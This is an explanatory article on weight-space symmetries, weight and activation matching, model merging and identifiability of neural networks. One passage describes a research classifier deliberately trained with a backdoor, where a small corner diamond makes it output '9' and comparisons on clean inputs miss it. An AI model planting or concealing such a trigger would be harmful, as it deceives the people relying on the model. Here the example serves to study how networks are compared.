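# Why the weights of independently trained neural networks fail to match when their behaviour agrees

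## Two networks with the same outputs and different weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Two people can train the same kind of network on the same photographs and get networks that answer almost identically but have weights that look unrelated. Part of the explanation is that some reorderings of the weights leave a network's answers unchanged, but the rest is still disputed.

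The computation runs in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of its entries, and hands the result on. Layers between the input and the output are *hidden layers*, and a single entry in a hidden layer's list is a *hidden unit*, or neuron. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers that fix how strongly each unit feeds into each unit of the next layer. Most networks also add a constant, the *bias*, to each sum; "the weights" usually means weights and biases together. In the plainest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, one layer computes

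$$z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $z_\ell$ is the incoming list, $W_\ell$ is a table of weights, $b_\ell$ holds the biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer usually leaves $\sigma$ out.

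A hidden unit's *activation* is the value it takes on a particular input. Weights are fixed after training, while activations change with the input, so two networks can be compared internally in two different ways, by their weights or by their activations.

Training means adjusting the weights to reduce the *training loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. Developers normally draw the starting weights at random (*random initialisation*) and shuffle the order of the batches.

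Two networks are *independently trained* when they come from separate runs, each with its own random starting weights and batch order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses the phrase this way for networks of equivalent architecture, and also allows the training settings or datasets to differ. Researchers often call such runs different "seeds", after the number that starts the random number generator. *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, is a public collection of language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes.

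Reproducing a trained network exactly is hard. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and removed the sources of randomness one by one. With the same starting weights and batch order, runs on an ordinary processor produced identical networks. On graphics processors, which do not always perform arithmetic in the same order, the weights diverged within 100 training steps, and the finished networks gave different predictions for 3.7% of test images.

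### How much agreement counts as the same behaviour

"These two networks behave the same" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

Equal accuracy is the weakest form of agreement. When Bhojanapalli's group let both the starting weights and the batch order vary between runs, every run scored close to 91.7% on CIFAR-10, yet any two runs gave different answers on about 8% of the test images. Two classifiers that are each wrong 8.3% of the time could disagree on anywhere from none to 16.6% of the images, depending on whether their mistakes coincide. Some of the disagreement was on images that a given network classified correctly, so the runs did not differ only on hard images that they all got wrong in different ways.

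A stronger condition is equal outputs on a stated set of test inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) separates measures that compare only the top-scoring answer from those that compare the full list of probabilities. Two networks that both pick "cat", one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%, agree on the first kind of measure but differ on the second.

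Full probabilities are often compared using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) from separate random starts on a bracket-matching task. Three of the four pairs McCann compared had an average divergence below 0.0001 on bracket sequences, which is very close agreement.

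Ordinary language models trained from different random seeds produce approximately the same outputs at best, and how closely they agree depends on their size and the stage of training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions converged early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed that last phase.

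Two networks can also agree on a test set only because of the inputs it contains. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the inputs may simply be easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out differences. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of house-number digits with a deliberate backdoor. They added a small black diamond to one corner of a tenth of the training images and labelled all of those images "9". A comparison on clean images does not reveal the backdoor, because only the diamond triggers it.

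The strongest condition is that two networks give equal outputs on every possible input. This is what *functionally equivalent* usually means, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines it as realising the same mapping across the whole input domain. Testing sampled inputs, however many, will not normally establish equivalence. An argument from the structure of the network can, and for some changes to the weights that argument is short.

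### Changing the weights and keeping the function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a pair of networks small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases. The first two columns below show their example, and the third shows the result of a different change to the same starting network. Each pair of numbers in the upper rows gives the weights from the first and second entries of the previous layer.

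| | Original | Hidden units swapped | First hidden unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into hidden unit 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (10, 0) |
| Weights into hidden unit 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Weights into output 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0.3, 0) |
| Weights into output 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Activations on input (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 10 and 2 |
| Outputs on input (1, 1) | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

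The three networks give the same outputs for every input, not just (1, 1). In each network, the first output is three times the ReLU of the first input, and the second output is twice the ReLU of the second input.

No position holds a non-zero weight in both the original and the swapped network. The squared differences between corresponding weights add up to 30, which is exactly twice the sum of the original network's squared weights (15) and roughly what one would expect from two unrelated sets of numbers of this size. The swapped network is the original with its hidden units listed in a different order, but anyone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the two were unrelated. For the rescaled network, the squared differences add up to about 88, and increasing the scaling factor beyond 10 would raise the total without limit.

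Both changes work in networks of any size. The swap is a case of *permutation symmetry*. Take any hidden layer, reorder its units, and let each unit keep its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. In the notation of Ainsworth's group, with $P$ the matrix that does the reordering, the new weights are

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top .$$

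Since $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, reordering the entries before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterward. The next layer's weights then undo the reordering, because $P^\top P$ is the identity. This holds for any such $\sigma$.

The rescaling is a case of *scaling symmetry*, which does depend on the choice of $\sigma$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the condition as $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive number $\alpha$. ReLU satisfies this condition, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. A negative factor does not work, since ReLU of −1 is 0 rather than −1. Older activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out for large inputs, do not have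 this scaling symmetry.

A *symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged on every input, and applying one to a set of weights gives an *equivalent copy*. Transformers also have a rotation symmetry. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) found that one can recover the weights of many ReLU networks from their functions, up to permutation and scaling.

Reordering hidden units alone gives a network an enormous number of equivalent copies. A layer of 512 units, a modest width, has 512 factorial (512 × 511 × … × 1) orderings, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>1166</sup>. Each layer's orderings multiply with the next layer's, so three such layers have nearly 10<sup>3500</sup> (*Git Re-Basin* lists 10<sup>3498</sup>, apparently from rounding down the exponent for each layer). For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the paper gives 10<sup>55109</sup>, compared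 with an upper estimate of 10<sup>82</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Scaling adds infinitely many more copies, because each hidden unit has a positive factor that can be adjusted freely.

Training does not favour one ordering over another, so which copy a run ends at depends on the random seed, and two runs can end at copies that are very far apart. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as a key part of why independently trained networks look isolated from each other in weight space, where each point is one possible setting of the weights. Comparing their raw weights is therefore close to meaningless. A sensible comparison first searches the equivalent copies of one network for the copy nearest to the other network. Researchers call this search *alignment* or *matching*.

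### From behaviour to mechanism to weights

If two networks behave the same, one might expect a good enough search to match their weights. This expectation depends on two plausible assumptions. The first is that the networks share a *mechanism*, meaning the internal computation that produces the outputs. The second is that networks with the same mechanism have the same weights, apart from symmetries.

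Either of the two steps can fail without the other. The step from behaviour to mechanism fails when networks reach the same answers by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. One can sort the list and check the result, or look for duplicates. They wrote six such procedures into transformers by hand and generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks scored above 96%. Similar accuracy is the weakest kind of agreement, but even identical outputs would not show that two networks use the same method, because a correct sorting method and a correct duplicate-finding method give the same answer on every list. The difference can matter in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns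 that of two networks with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts.

Whether networks with "the same mechanism" also have matching weights depends on how similar two networks must be to count as sharing a mechanism. The survey distinguishes weak universality, in which independently trained networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. It finds decent support for the weak version in patterns that recur across models, and less for the strong version, where the usual similarity scores have proved fragile. Weight matching requires a condition at least as strict as strong universality, because when two networks encode the same algorithm differently, there may be no symmetry that aligns their weights.

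Researchers disagree about what networks have in common even on toy problems. One group reported that networks trained on identical data for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) learned completely different circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined those networks and concluded that they all use one class of geometric structure, under certain conditions on how they represent their inputs. Some of the wider disagreement is probably about definitions. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) observes that studies for and against universality differ drastically in what they count as equivalent.

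A failure to match two networks' weights does not prove that their mechanisms differ. The outputs of McCann's bracket-matching transformers agreed closely. Yet after a search through the architecture's symmetries, the worst-matching table of weights still had a mean squared difference between 6.8 and 8.6, thousands of times the 0.001 threshold for a match that McCann had set beforehand. The networks may work differently, but they may also work the same way at some level that weights do not capture, or the search may have missed a better match.

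Interpretability researchers care about the answer because explaining a network takes a lot of time and compute, and they would like to do it only once. Sun and Toneva write that if a small model and a large model share an interpretation, researchers can analyse the small one and apply the result to the large one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had some practical success with this, using a linear map plus a shift to transfer sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's activations into more interpretable features) from smaller language models to larger ones. Starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%.

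When McCann applied a sparse autoencoder from one transformer directly to the activations of another with the same architecture and task, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotating the activations fixed most of the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

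## How weight error and activation error are measured and minimised

Finding the equivalent copy of one network nearest to another requires measuring the distance between either their weights or their activations. The two distances can differ by any amount, and the methods for minimising them require different amounts of computation and fail in different ways.

### Weight error and activation error

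Write $\Theta_A$ for the full list of weights and biases in network A, and $\Theta_B$ for the corresponding list in network B. The *weight error* is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries:

$$E_{\text{weight}} = \lVert \Theta_A - \Theta_B \rVert^2$$

Papers report the squared weight error in different forms. Some divide it by the number of weights, which turns a total of 100 in a network with a million weights into 0.0001. Others take the square root and report a distance, so a 20% cut in distance is a 36% cut in squared error.

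*Activation error* also requires a set of inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If $z^A_\ell(x_i)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ of network A on input $x_i$, then the unit-by-unit error for that layer is

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z^A_\ell(x_i) - z^B_\ell(x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

The choice of inputs matters here too, as it did for the backdoored digit classifier.

Comparing unit by unit also assumes that whatever one unit of A represents sits in a single unit of B. A looser comparison allows any linear map $T$ between the two layers:

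$$\min_T \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z^A_\ell(x_i) - T z^B_\ell(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Suppose that A's two units have activations 3 and 1 on some input, while B's two units hold the sum and difference of A's, which are 4 and 2. No reordering of B's units gives 3 and 1, but a linear map does, since half the sum of 4 and 2 is 3 and half their difference is 1. On the inputs used for fitting, the best linear map never has a larger error than the best reordering, because a reordering is itself a linear map. But when there are no more inputs than units, some linear map will usually reproduce A's activations exactly, whatever B computes, so the error should be measured on inputs that weren't used for fitting.

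*Output error* is the same quantity for the final layer only, so it does not depend on how the network arrived at its outputs. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) calls this kind of measure "function space distance". The squared distance depends only on the mean and covariance of the difference between the two networks' outputs. The paper uses this to estimate the output error from summary statistics of the data, without the individual inputs.

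If the weight error is zero, all the other errors are zero too. The reverse is not true, as the swapped and rescaled networks in the previous section show.

### How a change in the weights changes the outputs

For small changes there is a simple link between weight error and output error. Let $w$ be a network's weights, $f(x; w)$ its list of outputs, and $d$ a small change to the weights. To a first approximation,

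$$f(x; w + d) \approx f(x; w) + J(x)\,d,$$

where $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. The squared change in the outputs is then about $d^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\, d$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$E_{\text{output}} \approx d^\top M d, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

The entry of $M$ for a pair of weights is the product of an output's derivatives with respect to those two weights, summed over the outputs and averaged over the inputs. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) calls this kind of matrix a "squared Jacobian" and derives the Gauss–Newton method, a classic optimisation algorithm, from the same approximation.

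Weight error, $d^\top d$, depends only on the size of the weight difference $d$, while output error also depends on its direction. Suppose a single ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and an input of 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a weight error of 0.02 and changes the output from 1 to 1.21, a squared error of about 0.044. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives the same weight error but changes the output to 0.99, a squared error of 0.0001.

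Large networks have many directions in weight space that barely affect the outputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, at most 10,000 independent directions can change the outputs to first order, so a network with a million weights has at least 990,000 directions that cause no first-order change on those inputs. *Error whitening* (2026) explains that small weight changes can move the outputs only in directions that the derivatives span, so such changes may be unable to remove some output differences.

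The approximation can fail badly for larger changes. Multiplying the same ReLU unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes its weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The squared weight distance is $9^2 + 0.9^2 = 81.81$, but the output error is zero. Activation error has the same problem when it is measured unit by unit, since on an input of 1 the unit's activation rises from 1 to 10, a squared error of 81. A linear map would remove that difference.

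In a chain of 20 linear units, each with a single weight of 1, the output equals the input. Raising every weight to 1.05 gives a squared weight distance of only $20 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$, but it multiplies the output by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. For an input of 1, the squared output error is about 2.73. The local formula predicts an error of 1 because it adds the 20 changes instead of compounding them. The rescaled unit has over 1,600 times the chain's weight error, but its output does not change.

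*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) accounts for how weight changes compound across layers. It bounds the growth of a layer's activations by a product with one factor per layer, and each factor includes one plus the relative change in that layer's weights. A small average difference in weights is therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour in a deep network than in a shallow one.

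### Matching activations

Ainsworth and colleagues describe three methods for choosing a reordering of B's hidden units. Activation matching is the simplest. It is a regression from B's activations to A's, restricted to maps that reorder the units:

$$P_\ell = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z^A_\ell(x_i) - P z^B_\ell(x_i) \rVert^2$$

To minimise activation error, we run both networks on the same inputs and record their activations. For each hidden layer, we score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by multiplying their activations on each input and summing the products. Reordering B's units does not change the overall size of B's activations, so the one-to-one matching with the highest total score also has the smallest squared difference.

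Choosing one cell in every row and column to maximise the total is a *linear assignment problem*. Standard solvers, such as the Hungarian algorithm, find the exact optimum in time polynomial in the number of units. The last step is to reorder B's weights to match the solution. Each layer's assignment problem is independent of the others, so a single pass through the network is enough.

Activation matching therefore cannot get stuck on a poorly scoring pairing, but the best-scoring pairing may not be a good match. The method needs data, and different data can give a different pairing. Units that stay at zero on every input score zero with every unit, so the solver pairs them arbitrarily. Differences in scale can also distort the scores. Using correlations instead of products removes these differences, and Ainsworth's group found that this worked equally well. But if the content of one unit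 in A is spread over several units in B, even the best reordering may be a poor match.

### Matching weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of B's hidden units that minimises $\lVert \Theta_A - \pi(\Theta_B) \rVert^2$. Written out by layer, and leaving out the biases, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert W^A_\ell - P_\ell W^B_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top \rVert^2 ,$$

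where $P_0$ and $P_L$ leave the network's inputs and outputs in place.

Weight error is easy to minimise when the networks have one hidden layer. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, called its signature, and pairs units by the squared distance between their signatures. For two networks, this is a single linear assignment problem.

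With two or more hidden layers, each table of weights between hidden layers has its rows reordered by one permutation and its columns by another, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours. Ainsworth's group proved that this makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof starts from quadratic assignment, a problem known to be hard, in which facilities must be placed at sites to minimise the cost of transport between them. Adding a large constant to the diagonal of one of the problem's two input tables, and subtracting it from the diagonal of the other, turns it into a matching problem whose best solutions must reorder rows and columns in the same way. A fast method for weight matching would therefore also solve quadratic assignment quickly.

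In practice, the algorithm settles for an approximate answer:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in a random order. At each layer, hold the neighbouring layers fixed and score every pair of units by how well both their incoming and their outgoing weights agree. In symbols, the table of scores is $W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1} (W^B_\ell)^\top + (W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1} W^B_{\ell+1}$.
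3. Solve the resulting linear assignment problem and reorder the layer.
4. Repeat the passes until nothing changes.

The procedure must stop, because every change brings the networks closer and there are finitely many orderings. It is also fast, taking 3 seconds on a single V100 graphics card for an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with 32 times the usual width. Repeated passes greatly improve the result. When Ainsworth's group averaged two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the averaged network scored 51% after full matching and about 7% after a single pass.

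However, the algorithm can stop at a match that is not the best one, even when a perfect match exists. For example, two networks, A and B, might each have one input, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output. In A, the signal travels through the first unit of each hidden layer. The weights into the first hidden layer are (1, 0), each unit in that layer feeds its counterpart in the second with weight 1, and the output weights are (1, 0). B is the same except that the signal travels through the second units, so its input and output weights are both (0, 1). Swapping the two units in each of B's hidden layers makes it identical to A.

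The weight error starts at 4. Swapping the units in only the first hidden layer corrects the input weights, which removes 2, but misaligns the weights between the hidden layers, which adds 4, so the total rises to 6. Swapping only the second hidden layer also raises it to 6. Swapping both would reduce it to 0, but the algorithm changes one layer at a time, so it stops immediately at 4. Activation matching finds both swaps in one pass, because only A's first units and B's second units are active on any positive input.

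Real networks are usually easier to match than this example. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth's group shuffled a network's units at random, and the algorithm recovered the original order exactly in three or four passes.

The architecture also limits which reorderings are possible. Residual networks have skip connections, which add the activations of an earlier layer to those of a later one. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that layers joined in this way must share a single ordering unless the connection has weights of its own. The failures that Ainsworth's group reported include ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries.

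### Matching by the loss of the averaged network

Neither error directly measures whether averaging the two networks produces a working one. The third method, the straight-through estimator, optimises for this by searching for the reordering of B that gives the lowest training loss when averaged with A.

A reordering is a discrete choice, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to it. The method therefore introduces a second, freely adjustable set of weights, which starts out equal to A's. At each step it uses the weight-matching algorithm to find the reordering of B closest to these free weights. It then averages the reordered B with A and computes the averaged network's loss on training examples. It uses the gradient of that loss to update the free weights, as though the reordering step had passed them through unchanged.

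Because the free weights start at A's, the first reordering is the weight-matching solution, and later steps are meant to improve on it. The method requires training data, a loss function and a full training loop, so it takes far more computation than the other two. It gave Ainsworth's group their best average results, though by a fairly small margin. It has no guarantee, because it uses a substitute for the true gradient and each step relies on an approximate solution to an NP-hard problem.

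Ainsworth's group also tried picking the copy of B that lies in the direction where A's loss falls most steeply. The loss dipped at first but then rose to a high barrier on the way to B, so the slope around one network is a poor guide to where the other lies.

### What weight matching aligns

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2025) measured how close weight matching brings two independently trained networks to each other. The table gives the average distance between them (the square root of the weight error) over five trials. VGG11 is a convolutional image network, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images.

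| Network and data | Before matching | After weight matching | After straight-through matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 799.8 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 711.1 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 118.3 |
| MLP, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 |

Weight matching cut the distance by only 7% for the two larger networks and by at most about 20% for any network, yet the averaged networks had a loss close to that of the originals. To check whether the small reduction in distance could explain this, Ito and colleagues predicted the loss barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around each network, which should be accurate if the networks are close. For ResNet20, the predicted barrier was 7.5 and the measured barrier was 0.17.

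The explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures the incoming activations along one direction (a right singular vector $v$), multiplies that measurement by a strength (the singular value $s$), and adds the result along one direction in the next layer (a left singular vector $u$). Reordering units can change the directions but not the strengths. In the hidden layers, the strengths were nearly the same across ten networks trained from different seeds, so almost all of the distance between their weights came from differences in direction.

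Minimising the weight error turns out to be the same as maximising

$$\sum_{\ell,i,j} s^A_{\ell,i}\, s^B_{\ell,j}\, \big(u^A_{\ell,i} \cdot P_\ell u^B_{\ell,j}\big)\big(v^A_{\ell,i} \cdot P_{\ell-1} v^B_{\ell,j}\big).$$

Pairs of directions with large singular values dominate this sum, so aligning them improves the weight match most. In the measurements, the singular vectors of the two networks were almost at right angles before matching. Afterward they were better aligned, especially those with large singular values, but the alignment reached only about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

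Partial alignment can be enough because a layer does not receive every possible input equally often. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two layers' weights and $z$ is the incoming activation, the average squared difference before the non-linearity is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W z \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Delta W \, C \, \Delta W^\top\big), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top].$$

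This is the formula $d^\top M d$ again, and it is exact for a single linear layer. Differences in directions that $z$ rarely takes add almost nothing to its value. Ito's group found that, in sufficiently wide networks, the incoming activations lie mostly along the directions with large singular values, which weight matching aligns best.

In weight matching, aligning singular vectors and reducing the distance between weights are two descriptions of the same objective. The study finds that most of the weight error remains after matching, but much of what remains has little effect on the activations. A large remaining weight error is therefore poor evidence that two layers do different things. However, the analysis treats one layer at a time, and the paper does not explain why weight matching works so well for networks with many layers.

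Activation matching gave similar distances and alignment. The straight-through method left the distances for the two larger networks essentially unchanged and the singular vectors almost unaligned, yet its averages also had low loss. But when the group matched networks B and C separately to A and then averaged B with C, the barrier between B and C for VGG11 was 2.17 after straight-through matching, compared with 0.14 after weight matching. The straight-through method seems to find an ordering that works for one particular pair, rather than a correspondence between units that carries over to other networks. The method in *Model Merging* aligns a whole collection of networks at once, so that following a unit from A to B to C and back to A always leads to the original unit.

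### Where weight matching and activation matching part ways

Weight and activation matching give similar results only under certain conditions. Sharma and colleagues found that the two perform equally well on wide networks at the end of training. But weight matching failed to align partly trained copies of VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11, before about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The ordering found at the end of training also worked on almost every earlier checkpoint, so good orderings existed at those stages but weight matching failed to find them.

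The same thing happened with pruned networks, in which most of the weights are zero. Weight matching failed on the pruned networks themselves, but the ordering found for the unpruned networks worked well on them. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while deleting weights at random made the match worse. This suggests that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Sharma's group judged activation matching more robust overall, though neither method was better in every case.

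Matching can fail even when the networks are fully trained. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024) compared matching methods on trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*. For VGG11, the barrier was 1.27 without matching, 0.57 after activation matching and 1.56 after weight matching. For VGG16, both methods raised the barrier. Width may partly explain these results. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the original demonstrations relied on layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, and on networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline, although the MLPs that Ainsworth's group trained on MNIST needed neither.

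Navon's group also trained a neural network to do the matching. They trained it partly on networks that they had shuffled and perturbed with noise, so they knew the correct ordering. It then predicts an ordering for a new pair of networks in a single forward pass. On VGG11 it reduced the barrier to 0.29, and using its prediction as the starting point for a slower search reduced the barrier to 0.09.

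### Search methods from late 2026

The main weakness of layer-by-layer weight matching is that it fixes a definite ordering at every step. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, fix the ordering later. Their method works from the input layer to the output layer and computes the same table of scores as weight matching. It then blends the best assignment with a smoothed version of the whole table, so that other possible pairings still influence the neighbouring layers. Over three rounds it reduces the smoothed part to zero, which leaves a definite ordering, and it finishes with ordinary weight matching.

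The new method was tested on neural radiance fields, networks that each store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. On shuffled copies of a single network, the new method and plain weight matching matched every unit correctly. OT4P, an earlier method that uses gradient descent to search through rotations, matched about 99% of units correctly at its better settings.

Independently trained networks were much harder. Horioka's group averaged two such networks for each of eight scenes and measured the error in the images that the averages produced:

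| Method | Image error of the averaged network |
|---|---|
| No matching | 0.491 |
| OT4P, best setting | 0.489 |
| Weight matching | 0.294 |
| Straight-through | 0.268 |
| New method | 0.199 |
| Activation matching | 0.161 |

Activation matching still did better. Horioka and colleagues consider that comparison unequal, because activation matching needs input data and their method does not. The results come from one pair of random seeds, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable. But it is striking that OT4P, which recovers 99% of a known shuffle, did almost nothing for independently trained networks. Recovering a shuffle tests the search when a perfect match exists, and independently trained networks may not have one.

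Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, drop the goal of similarity altogether. They look for an ordering in which each network's weights give a response close to zero to the other network's activations. In the ideal case,

$$W^A_{\ell+1} P_\ell\, z^B_\ell = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad W^B_{\ell+1} P_\ell^\top z^A_\ell = 0 .$$

The two computations can then run in the averaged network without interfering with each other. Each layer becomes a separate quadratic assignment problem, which is still hard to solve, but a choice in one layer no longer affects the others. The method allows fractional assignments, improves them step by step with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and rounds the result to a permutation. One version uses activations and another uses only weights.

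For VGG-11 at its normal width on CIFAR-10, the original networks had a mean accuracy of 86.7%. Averaging their weights gave 60.9% with no matching, 80.4% with weight matching, and 87.1% with the weights-only version of the new method. For a ResNet-20 with 16 times the normal width, weight matching gave 85.3% and the activation version of the new method gave 92.0%, about the same as the originals. Weight matching did better only for MLPs on MNIST, where it gave 97.6% and the new method gave at most 97.1%.

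The new method also worked on networks trained on different tasks, such as one trained on handwritten digits and another on clothing. The merged networks behaved much like an ensemble, which runs both networks and adds up their outputs. Averaging two networks can therefore work well either because their units correspond or because their units hardly interact. A low loss at the midpoint does not distinguish between these cases, but the weight and activation errors after matching can help distinguish them.

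## When identical outputs determine the weights

A search for a match between two networks' weights can fail because no match exists. But for some kinds of network, two networks that give the same output on every possible input must have the same weights, apart from known symmetries. Such weights are called *identifiable*.

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines identifiability relative to a family of weights and a set of inputs. A theorem about networks that agree on every possible input may not hold for networks that agree only on a finite set of photographs, and a theorem about some weights may not cover the ones that training produces.

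Tanh networks are the simplest case. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, cite an earlier proof that these sign flips and the reordering of units account for all the redundancy in tanh networks. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes a similar theorem that, under a few mild conditions, two tanh networks with the same function also have the same architecture. ReLU networks are harder because they have more symmetries.

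### Reading the weights off the folds

A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at folds. The output changes linearly with the input until a hidden unit switches between zero and a positive value, where the slope changes. The inputs at which a unit switches form its *boundary*.

A first-layer unit switches where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, so with two inputs its boundary is a straight line. The boundary of a second-layer unit is straight until it crosses a first-layer boundary, and there it bends. Suppose that two first-layer units compute ReLU($x_1$) and ReLU($x_2$), and a second-layer unit computes

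$$\text{ReLU}\big(2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big).$$

Where both inputs are positive, its boundary is the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$, with slope −2. Where $x_1$ is negative, the first unit is off and the boundary is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$. The change of slope from −2 to 0 shows that the weight from the first unit is twice the weight from the second. Anyone who can query the network could measure this without access to its weights.

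In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Query the network at points along a random line and search for the places where the slope of the output changes. Each one lies on some unit's boundary.
2. Find more boundary points close to each of these and fit a flat surface (a hyperplane) through them.
3. Check whether the boundary continues along that hyperplane far from the starting point. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives that unit's incoming weights and bias, up to a scaling factor and a sign.
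4. Follow each remaining boundary across those of the layer already recovered. The bend at each crossing gives one weight, and together the bends also settle the missing signs in the earlier layer.
5. Repeat for the next layer.

Rolnick and Körding proved that this works for fully connected ReLU networks under two conditions, except for a set of networks with zero volume in weight space. The boundaries of any two connected units must cross somewhere, and neighbouring regions must compute different linear functions. The second condition fails if a whole layer outputs zero for some inputs, because folds made by earlier units then disappear from the output.

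If two units' boundaries never cross, the outputs may not determine the weight between them. For example, a second-layer unit might be off whenever a particular first-layer unit is on. The weight between them then either multiplies zero or feeds a unit that is off, so a small change to it has no effect on the output. Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with such undetermined weights take up a positive share of weight space, so they can't be dismissed as isolated exceptions.

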